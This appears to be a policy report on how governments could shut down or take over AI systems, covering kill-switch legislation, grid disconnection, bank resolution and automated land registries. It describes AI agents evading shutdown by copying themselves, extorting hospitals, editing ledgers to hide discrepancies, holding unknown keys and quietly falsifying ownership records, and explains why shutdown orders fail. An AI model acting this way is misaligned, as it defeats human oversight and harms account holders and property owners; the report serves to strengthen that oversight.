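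If nobody shuts the AI agent down voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with grid disconnection as a weak backstop. They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that US grid rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. By the time a court order arrived, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

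Finding the agent is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Regulators could narrow the search by requiring data centres to disclose their major customers and shutdown procedures when they apply for a large grid connection.

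Backup power can keep data centres running after a government cuts off their electricity, and they have spent decades preparing for such a loss. The white paper points to two recent cases in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. In February 2025 about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power at once when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, and the sudden fall in demand forced the grid operator to act quickly to stabilise the system. Cutting off several large sites at once could therefore endanger everyone else's supply without stopping the computers. The Energy Department's requests to run on generators also give operators practice at doing without the grid.

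The data centre housing the agent might have other tenants, such as a hospital or a payment company, and a court would have to weigh their losses before ordering the utility to cut off the whole site. Disconnecting only the agent's machines requires the data centre operator's help, which takes the government back to rung 4.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately leave out two kinds of case. The first is a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Truman's seizure of the steel mills somewhat supports the idea that officials can act first and argue in court later. The second is an agent that can move to new computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. Cutting the power would probably fail against such an agent anyway. Their finding therefore applies only to systems that are moderately dangerous, run on identifiable hardware and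 cannot move quickly.

This legal gap may matter in only a narrow range of cases. A data centre operator that learned its tenant was extorting hospitals would usually have good reason to switch off the machines, and no law would prevent it. The gap matters most when the operator doubts the evidence, fears a lawsuit from the tenant or has lost control of its own systems. These circumstances are plausible, but they arise less easily than the finding about electricity law alone suggests.

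*What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, cites experts who draw a similar line between local and global shutdowns. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considers a local shutdown technically trivial, since somebody can unplug a cable, but a global one almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests designing every data-centre chip to stop working unless an authority sends it a keep-alive signal every minute or so. Authorities could then stop the chips running a rogue system without having to find them. But a fault in the signal could also halt vital services, unless the designers exempted the chips that run them.

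### Laws and bills that would create a shutdown power

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The leading US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had compromised Hugging Face.

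The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut it down. It would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could update these definitions every year.

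After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
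- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A very large developer could therefore afford to delay for a while, although the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

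The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and systems that nobody offers to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, the incident behind the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have triggered the bill. The bill also concentrates on rung 3. In the white paper's scenario, the developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the mid-sized firm that runs it probably earns too little to be covered.

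The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal agency that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, consider the warnings behind that proposal spurious and the reckless construction of data centres the bigger threat. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain's government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

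Some states already allow utilities to cut off data centres during electricity shortages. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025) describes a Texas law of June 2025 that provides for disconnecting large electricity users when demand is excessive. New sites of 75 megawatts or more must have equipment that lets utilities disconnect them. The same equipment could cut off grid power to a rogue AI, though backup generators might keep it running. However, the law allows utilities to use it only for shortages. Texas legislators could add rogue AI as another ground for disconnection, which would close part of the gap that Colgan and colleagues describe.

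NERC has started work on reliability standards for large AI data centres. It wants to prevent sudden swings in their demand from causing wider outages, according to *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026). Such rules could make an abrupt disconnection safer for the grid.

### Who would run the service the next day

A shutdown order aimed at a developer may also disrupt companies that have done nothing wrong, such as utilities whose dispatch software runs on the developer's model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to warn them only "to the extent practicable". The Energy Department could then use section 202(c) to order power stations to generate, but operators would still have to dispatch them without that software.

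The bill touches on this problem by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the bill would not require utilities to keep a backup, and an earlier version would also be unsafe if it had the same fault. Developers would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the government might find another company to run the model and restore the service, but this would mean restarting a system that the government had just judged too dangerous to run.

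*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The longer this continues without fallbacks, the less credible a power to shut these systems down becomes. Vermeer argues in the Scientific American article that there are already incentives not to use even a simple kill switch, because stopping a system hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations.

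Seizing the utility instead of shutting down its AI would avoid the blackout, but the new managers would still depend on the same software. How useful it was to them would depend partly on whether it followed instructions from people newly put in charge, which researchers have begun to test. Bank authorities plan for a related problem when they prepare to take over a failing bank without interrupting payments. British ministers could take control of the Scunthorpe steelworks without knowing how to run a blast furnace because the workers there already did. Before relying on a similar takeover at a utility, a government would have to check that the utility still employed people who could run dispatch by hand, and pay to train them if it did not.

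## Taking over a failing bank that depends on outside computer systems

Governments have much more practice taking over banks than utilities or steelworks. *Resolution* is the legal procedure by which an authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its vital services going. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) does this. It has dealt with more than 500 bank failures since 2008, including 157 in 2010. Typically, the FDIC finds a buyer in advance, its staff arrive when the bank closes on a Friday, and the branches reopen within a few days under the buyer's name.

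Banks are also highly automated. A deposit is an entry in a database, and a payment is a set of messages between computers. Bank failures are therefore the best evidence of how a state can take control of a business that runs on software, and what it needs besides the legal right.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last weekend

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets and $175.4 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to S&P Global. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers worried about its losses on bonds withdrew $42 billion. They had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday.

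Regulators prefer to close a bank at the end of the working day, but SVB would have run out of cash first, so on Friday morning California's bank regulator took possession of the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Under federal law, a receiver immediately acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. The FDIC could give orders to the staff, sell assets and decide which contracts to keep. That day it created a temporary bank to pay out insured deposits, generally up to $250,000 per depositor. It also offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary.

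The FDIC spent the weekend looking for a buyer but received no acceptable bid. Just after 6 pm Eastern time on Sunday, federal authorities announced that they would protect every deposit, because they feared runs on other banks. Greenberg Traurig's *The 2023 Banking Contagion* explains that the FDIC then moved all the deposits and substantially all the assets to a *bridge bank*. A bridge bank is a full-service bank that the FDIC runs until it can sell the bank.

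Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Take Unprecedented Action to Strengthen Public Confidence in Banking System* (2023) describes the plan for SVB's 17 branches to open at their normal hours on Monday morning, with full access to deposits. Customers kept their cards, cheques and online accounts. The FDIC appointed a new chief executive and told suppliers that the bridge bank had taken over their contracts and would pay them, and that they were legally required to keep working. On 26 March the FDIC agreed to sell the bank to First Citizens, and depositors automatically became First Citizens customers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Silicon Valley Bank*.

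The FDIC gained control within hours but had more trouble keeping the business intact. The bridge bank started with about $119 billion in deposits, and First Citizens took over only about $56 billion. The FDIC speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (October 2025) compares bridge banks to melting ice cubes. The agency now aims to sell a large failed bank over a single weekend. If no buyer appears, it would run the bank itself, but only briefly. A weekend sale gives bidders about two days to examine the bank, so its records must be complete and easy to search from the start.

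The FDIC's own systems were also a weakness. Its old computer model for comparing bids often took days to run, while the replacement takes hours. In *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the agency's inspector general judged that its readiness before the 2023 failures was "not sufficiently mature", as quoted by Banking Dive. FDIC OIG (2025) adds that the agency's divisions had not coordinated well enough on whether their systems could handle a large failure, or on how to secure a failed bank's computers. In 2026 the inspector general warned that staff cuts could make the FDIC less able to handle the next failure, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

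### Keeping the suppliers

To open the bank on Monday, a receiver needs the *core banking software*, which records balances and posts transactions, and the computers that run it, which may belong to a cloud company. It also needs access to payment networks, or customers can see their money but cannot send it. Above all, it needs accurate customer records to know whom to pay.

Many banks rent most of their computer systems. PYMNTS's *Inspector General Warns FDIC Oversight Failures Endanger Banks* reports that some technology companies serve more than 4,200 banks each. The FDIC and its partner agencies examined large suppliers of this kind 55 times between 2020 and 2023, or about 14 times a year.

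A supplier might want to drop a bank that has just failed. In the United States, most suppliers cannot terminate a contract without the receiver's consent for the first 90 days. After that, they cannot terminate merely because the bank has failed. British and EU laws also stop suppliers from cancelling because of a resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying and meets its other main obligations. A receiver may struggle to enforce such laws against a supplier abroad whose contract is governed by foreign law.

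Regulators therefore make banks prepare in advance. The Bank of England's operational continuity rules require larger banks to identify the services that support their critical functions, and to arrange for those services to continue through a resolution and any reorganisation that follows. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failures among the euro area's largest banks, expects each bank to keep a searchable catalogue of these services. It also expects contracts to require suppliers to keep working during a resolution and to serve whoever buys the business. Finally, it expects the bank to know which employees it cannot do without and how it would keep them.

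Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks' contracts with technology suppliers must require the suppliers to cooperate with resolution authorities. Banks must also have exit plans for important services. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical and inspect it. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with their inspections or requests for information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months.

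The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly developed AI models, although banks can rent them through the cloud companies. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a critical supplier, but they would hesitate to do this if the supplier hosted half the banks in the country.

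All these rules help a receiver to keep a service that works. They help much less when the records are wrong.

### Synapse and the missing deposits

Synapse Financial Technologies was a Californian company that connected financial apps to banks. It opened accounts for about 100 apps and their users, according to McWilliams (2024), the trustee in its later bankruptcy. Customers of the savings app Yotta saw personal balances, but their money was often pooled with many other people's savings in a bank account. The bank knew how much the pool held, and Synapse's ledger recorded each person's share. If a pool holds $100 and the ledger gives two customers $60 each, the bank cannot work out from the total which of them should lose money.

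Synapse had disagreed about the figures for years with Evolve Bank & Trust, its largest critic among those banks. Mikula (2025), in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*, cites a November 2022 email about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2024 Evolve's auditor asked Synapse to confirm a list of accounts. Synapse's lawyer replied that the list contained 113 accounts the company did not recognise and left out 29 it should have included. Evolve still received clean audits for every year from 2021 to 2024.

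Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, and in May its partner banks reported that about $219 million of customers' money was frozen. The FDIC could not become Synapse's receiver because Synapse was not a bank, and deposit insurance did not help because no bank had failed. On 24 May a court put Jelena McWilliams, a former FDIC chair, in charge of the company. By then Synapse had run out of money and dismissed all its employees.

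The court's order gave McWilliams, Synapse's bankruptcy trustee, authority over the company's systems and data, but not over the banks. Her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report* (2025) describes a ledger that outsiders found hard to navigate and banks that withheld information she needed. A software company helped without charge. She offered the data to federal and state regulators and to private companies, but none would take it over because preserving it was too expensive and complicated.

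The banks returned most of the $219 million after checking their own records. By February 2025, AMG National Trust had paid out more than 99% of the money it held and Lineage Bank about 95%. Evolve said it had paid what it calculated it owed, but would not disclose the total for its pooled accounts.

The banks held less than customers expected. Early court filings put the amount owed at about $265 million, which would make the gap $46 million. The trustee's later estimates of the gap ranged from $65 million to $95 million. Chapter11Cases' *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case* reports that she could not establish the exact figure, partly because some banks refused to provide data. Her team stopped reconciling the records because it could not afford to continue, according to PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*. The court later dismissed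 the bankruptcy case.

Losses varied widely among customers. NBC Connecticut reported that 13,725 Yotta customers had deposited $64.9 million and were offered $11.8 million, or about 18%. One customer with a balance of $10,328 learned that the bank would return 84 cents, according to Banking Dive.

Repayment now depends on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that can compensate victims from a fund of penalties. It may do so only in cases where someone has had to pay a penalty, so it sued Synapse and settled for $1. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025) defines each customer's loss as the balance in the app on 17 May 2024, minus what the banks have paid, plus interest. The order relies on the app's balances even though no one had worked out where the money went.

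On 28 November 2025 the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 from its Civil Penalty Fund for Synapse's victims. This matches the early estimate of the gap, but the size of the fund may have determined the sum. CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows that the fund had $47.3 million available two months earlier, and the sum is about 98% of that. If the true gap is $95 million, the money covers less than half of it.

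In May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB had not begun accepting claims, according to California DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026). The CFPB's March annual report did not list Synapse among the cases in which the agency expected payments to start by the end of September. Mikula calculates that in past cases the first payment came an average of 682 days after the judgment, which in this case would be late July 2027. California has also fined Yotta $1 million, but none of the fine goes to the people who lost money, as a former customer still missing about $30,000 pointed out to Banking Dive.

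A receiver with the FDIC's resources would probably have done better. It could have paid Synapse's engineers to stay for a few months, as the FDIC paid SVB's staff, and as a bank regulator it could have put more pressure on the banks. But the shortfall seems to have existed before the bankruptcy, so authority over Synapse could not have replaced the missing money. The practical remedy is to keep the records in agreement while everyone is still solvent. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks have direct access to records of who owns the money in many such pooled accounts, and reconcile them every day.

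### If AI agents ran the bank

Synapse's ledger was ordinary software. Suppose instead that a bank lets AI agents correct its ledger, manage its cash and check payments for signs of money laundering.

People could at least see that something was wrong at Synapse, because two sets of records disagreed. An AI agent with permission to edit both could make them agree without making either correct. A receiver would therefore want a copy of the ledger that the agents cannot change, and outside evidence such as the central bank's record of payments.

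An AI agent that manages the bank's cash might still be selling bonds or sending payments when the closing order arrives. The receiver would need to stop it immediately, then find out what it had already committed the bank to. The receiver might also have less time. A resolution weekend gives officials a pause partly because many payment systems close, but newer instant-payment networks run all weekend, and customers could have their own AI agents watching for bad news.

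If the receiver switches off the compliance agent, many payments must wait until someone else has checked them. Leaving the agent on makes the receiver responsible for decisions that the receiver may not be able to explain.

| To take over | The receiver would need | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to the version the bank was using, with its settings and instructions | The vendor honours the contract but has retired that version |
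| Credentials | A complete list of the agents' accounts and keys, and a way to cancel each one | An agent holds a key that no employee knew about |
| Logs | A protected record of what each agent read and did, and who authorised it | The only explanation for a changed balance is one the agent wrote |
| People | Staff who can question the agents' work and post entries by hand | They have left, or they work for the vendor |

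Current law helps most with the models, since a vendor generally cannot cancel its contract because the bank has failed. Paying staff to stay, as the FDIC did at SVB, works only if the bank still employs people who understand its systems.

AI could also make a receiver's job easier. Much of the trustee's difficulty at Synapse was the cost of having people interpret a huge, unfamiliar database, and AI agents might now do that work much more cheaply. But they could not have supplied the data that the banks withheld. A receiver would also be unwise to rely on the same model that had kept the failed bank's books.

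Financial authorities have paid more attention to banks' dependence on AI than to what a receiver would do with a failed bank's AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that trouble at one of a few AI suppliers could affect the whole financial system, especially if banks could not switch quickly to another. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 on how authorities can monitor AI use and measure reliance on a few suppliers. Neither explains how to take over a failed bank's AI agents. The FDIC's October 2025 speech on resolving large banks does not mention AI.

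That speech proposes relying less on written plans and more on tests of what banks can actually do. For a bank run by AI agents, one such test would be to suspend the agents' permission to move money on a Friday evening, give an outside team control, and see whether the team could produce correct balances and make payments by Monday morning.

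## Ownership records kept by automated registries

A utility usually proves that it owns the land under a power station by pointing to an entry in a land register, and its shareholders can replace the board only if other records list them as shareholders. Software now keeps most of these records. If the software entered the wrong name, a court would eventually have to decide whether to accept the entry, but banks and police would probably act on it in the meantime.

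### Registers that prove ownership and registers that create it

A *register of title* is an official record that proves ownership or, in some countries, creates it. Most US counties instead record copies of deeds without guaranteeing that the deeds are valid, and recording a forged deed does not make it valid. A buyer's lawyer or title insurer therefore reads back through the copies to check that each seller owned the property.

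Robert Torrens introduced a different approach in South Australia in 1858. Under a *Torrens system*, the buyer becomes the owner when the registrar enters the buyer's name, and nobody needs to study older deeds. This makes sales cheaper and safer for buyers, but it makes a wrong entry harder to undo. In *Frazer v Walker* (1967), a New Zealand woman had forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of the couple's property. The lender registered the mortgage and later sold the property to Walker, who didn't know about the forgery. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that Walker owned it.

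Torrens systems make an exception for people who register through their own fraud. A thief who registers a stolen house can lose it, but an innocent person who buys it from the thief can often keep it.

In England and Wales, the Land Registration Act 2002 also makes the registered person the legal owner even if the transfer was forged, but it gives courts more room to reverse the entry.

### Who owns a share

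Cede & Co., a nominee of the Depository Trust Company, is the registered owner of most shares in US public companies. Banks and brokers set up the depository in the 1970s to stop moving paper certificates around. The depository records how many shares each broker holds, and each broker records how many belong to each customer. The customer owns a *security entitlement*, a set of rights against the broker and a stake in the broker's pool of shares.

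These layers of records do not always match. When the food company Dole settled a lawsuit over its 2013 buyout, shareholders submitted apparently valid claims for 49.2 million shares, although only 36.8 million qualified. Short selling explained part of the excess. When a trader borrows shares and sells them, both the lender and the buyer may see the shares in their accounts. In 2017 a Delaware judge had the money paid through the depository and left the brokers to sort out who should receive it.

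Voting also passes through several computer systems. The fund manager T. Rowe Price had undisputed authority to vote its funds' shares in the computer maker Dell. It publicly opposed Dell's 2013 buyout, but its automated voting system cast a default vote in favour. Delaware law lets shareholders ask a court for a higher price only if they did not vote for the deal, so the funds lost that right. T. Rowe Price paid its clients $194 million in compensation.

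### A house sale through an electronic registry

HM Land Registry keeps the register for England and Wales, which has more than 27 million titles. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), 98% of applications to change the register now arrive digitally. The table traces an ordinary house sale.

| Step | What software can decide | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's lawyer checks the title | It answers 90% of requests for guaranteed information instantly | The lawyer reads the result, and caseworkers answer the other requests |
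| The seller signs the transfer | For the most secure electronic signatures, it checks the seller's identity, partly by facial recognition | The seller agrees to the sale, and a witness attends if the seller signs on paper |
| The seller's lender releases its mortgage | A message from the lender's computer can remove the mortgage from the register | The lender arranges for repayment |
| The buyer's lawyer applies for registration | It looks for missing information and compares key details with existing records | The lawyer pays the tax and submits the application |
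| The registry examines the application | It completes some simple changes by itself | Caseworkers handle complex applications, and can ask an AI assistant to find the relevant guidance |
| The registry warns the current owner | It sends a message when an application arrives | The owner must have signed up, read the message and object |

The buyer becomes the legal owner at registration, which comes after payment. The registry completes half of these applications within eight days, but some wait for months. It plans to automate applications to register residential mortgages in 2026–27, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes “step-change in automation” with digital remortgage*.

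Automation could reduce mistakes. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reports that HM Land Registry missed a target for tackling errors in 2024–25. The registry says that new entries have since become more accurate. But a faulty program can repeat one mistake many times. The registry processed 4.6 million changes last year, so if software handled them all, a fault that affected one in a thousand would produce 4,600 wrong entries.

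Some of the automatic checks would also miss an error in the register, because they compare an application with what the register already contains. The warning to the owner is a more independent check, because the owner knows whether the house is for sale. More than 900,000 people have active accounts for these warnings. In one case, a report to the registry's fraud line led investigators to 29 applications on properties across London and the South East. The registry cancelled the fraudulent ones, and the main offender was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2025.

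### When the registers of Ukraine and Slovakia went offline

On 19 December 2024 hackers disabled registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 databases. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* names Russian military intelligence as the main suspect. The property register stayed offline for 32 days, until 20 January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) explains that nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on property during that time.

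XakNet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed to have deleted the Ukrainian justice ministry's data and backup copies in Poland. The justice minister said no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Notaries had continued some of their work during the outage. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reports that when the registers of wills and powers of attorney came back online, the ministry allowed five business days to enter what notaries had done.

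Sales did not resume immediately after the property register restarted. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that the ministry limited notaries' access while enforcement officers updated the list of encumbrances, such as court seizures. Otherwise, an owner whose flat had been seized during the outage might have sold it to a buyer who could not see the seizure.

A ransomware attack on Slovakia's real estate register began on 5 January 2025. The attackers encrypted data and demanded more than a million dollars. The register is the only one that contains information on who owns Slovak land and buildings, according to Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025). Radio Slovakia International's *Slovak Interior Ministry confirms cadastre system hit by foreign cyber-attack* (2025) reports that registry employees were told not to switch on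 their computers.

Nine days after the attack, officials still could not say when the data would be restored. But opposition politicians quoted in TASR's *Opposition* said the registry had four backups and the attackers had compromised only one. Comparing the copies would help show which data were sound.

The attack should not have been a complete surprise, because Slovakia's state auditors had found serious faults in the system in 2019 and referred them to the police. The Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic's *Land registry deposits delayed* describes twelve outdated systems that did not connect to one another. It also explains that property rights in Slovakia begin, change or end through registration. A buyer who had paid but was not yet registered therefore could not become the owner until the registry was working again.

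Both attacks prevented new transfers but didn't take property away from existing owners, and everyone noticed at once. A hacker or a misaligned AI system that quietly changed a few entries could do more lasting damage, because the backups would copy the changes. If a registry keeps each daily backup for 30 days and somebody discovers a false entry after 60, every backup contains it. The registry would then need an older archive or documents that somebody else had kept.

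### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when a court has little evidence except the computer's own records. The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing this accounting system, supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of the branches, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon reported. Many said they had taken nothing and could not explain the missing money.

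Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting using Horizon data, according to Law Gazette. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases. Some subpostmasters went to prison, and a public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu employees could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until 24 May 2024, when Parliament passed an act that quashed them together (Mayer Brown, 2025), by which time some people had waited more than 20 years.

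A change in the rules of evidence made these convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical. Computer Weekly reports that it had consulted prosecutors, including the Post Office. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts again presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

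A defendant can rebut the presumption, in principle with little evidence. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains. But a subpostmaster could hardly identify a software fault without the error logs, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

The government blames the convictions mainly on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. On this view, changing the presumption would not stop a prosecutor from misleading a court. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a blog about the affair, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption could still have mattered, since nobody has to quote a rule that both sides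 take for granted. The two explanations are also compatible, because the presumption left defendants to find the fault and poor disclosure kept them from doing so.

The legal presumption that computers work correctly is still in force. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on it from January to April 2025, and on 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished it. One member said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict procedure for authenticating evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment's sponsor withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of court.

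The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Phone records, bank statements and speed cameras all depend on computers, so prosecutors could face a great deal of extra work. The committee approved the draft for consultation with the Lords who had taken part in the debate. The draft concerns the existing conditions for admitting hearsay, so it would not abolish the presumption. The amended rules made in June left the hearsay section unchanged.

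The United States is also undecided. A proposed Rule 707 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards that apply to expert witnesses. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended more study before any action.

A court that presumes an AI system's logs are correct could repeat the Horizon mistake, because the logs might come from the same system whose conduct is in dispute. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, asked how people could challenge such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

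### How courts correct a register

In 2021 a clergyman named Mike Hall returned to his house in Luton, England, and found that someone had impersonated him and sold it for £131,000. The land register already listed the buyer as the owner. Police had little reason to doubt an official public record, and they initially told Hall that this was a civil matter.

English law offers two main remedies for a false entry. The first is *rectification*, in which a court or the registry changes the register back. However, the law usually protects an innocent buyer who is living in the property, unless the buyer was careless or leaving the entry alone would be unjust. The registry can then pay an *indemnity*, or compensation, to whoever loses out. Torrens systems often have a similar compensation fund. These payments work well for isolated frauds, but they give an owner money instead of land, and a mass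 falsification could exhaust a fund.

To correct an entry, a court needs evidence from outside the registry, such as a signed contract, a mortgage file, a tax bill, an old survey or a neighbour's memory. Some outside evidence has become scarcer in England, where the 2002 Act abolished the paper land certificates that owners used to receive. Secure electronic signatures may partly make up for the loss, because they reveal whether anyone has altered a document after signing. A lawyer who keeps a signed copy can provide evidence that does not depend on the registry's computers.

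Courts and commissions can rebuild lost records, but slowly. In 1999 retreating Serbian authorities took many of Kosovo's land records with them. A United Nations commission spent several years ruling on about 29,000 claims to homes, using whatever documents it could find. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records claims for wartime destruction, also accepts claims from owners whose title does not appear in the state's property register.

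Keeping a good backup is much cheaper than rebuilding lost ownership records. Estonia stores copies of important databases, including its land register, in a data centre in Luxembourg that has legal protections similar to an embassy's. Even if every server in Estonia failed, officials could still find out who owned what.

### Digital assets and the law of control

Under land law, a court can order the registrar to change an entry, but many digital assets, such as bitcoin, have no registrar. Whoever has the private key, a long secret number, can transfer the asset. A court must usually find that person or ask an exchange to help, since reversing the records themselves is much harder.

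US law now gives legal weight to control of the record. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most states have now adopted, covers *controllable electronic records*. To control one, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control, and be able to show that they have these powers, for example by using a key. The article allows some sharing of these powers.

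A thief who gains control of a digital asset does not become its owner, but someone who pays for the asset and obtains control in good faith, without knowing of anyone else's claim, takes it free of such claims. As in a Torrens system, the original owner may then have to pursue the thief for money. So if a company gives an AI agent the key to its digital assets and the agent sells them without permission, an innocent buyer may be entitled to keep them, and a court may be unable to undo the sale.

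Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right enforceable in court, such as a debt. The Act does not define control and leaves the details to judges.

A claim to an asset can fail for lack of evidence even when the law recognises the asset as property. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a High Court judge in London accepted that the cryptocurrency Tether could be property. But Fabrizio D'Aloia, who said fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million from him, lost his claim against an exchange because he could not prove that his coins had gone there.

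### What a false entry would achieve

Suppose an AI system with access to a land register replaced a utility's name with that of a shell company. The utility's employees would still be running the power station, and the station's loan agreements, insurance policies and tax bills would still name the utility. A court could restore the entry, because the change would not give the shell company a better right to the land. The company would have a better chance of profiting if it quickly sold or mortgaged the site to someone who didn't know about the change, but few people would buy a working power station without visiting it.

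Smaller properties and digital assets are more vulnerable, because buyers more often rely on the record alone. If software falsified just 1% of the titles in England and Wales, 270,000 entries would be wrong, more than nine times the number of claims the Kosovo commission decided. A clean backup could correct most of them without a lawsuit. If the backups were also wrong, the courts would have to examine other evidence one property at a time, and their own computer systems might be unreliable too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a fault in the English courts' computer system that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten.

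Legal title can survive a false record if someone outside the system can show that the record is false. Subpostmasters had no such evidence for years, and courts accepted records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. A registry can reduce this risk by keeping dated copies of its records that its own software cannot change, giving some of them to another institution, and having people regularly compare a sample with the live register and owners' documents.

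## Human authority over self-executing code: The DAO and Tornado Cash

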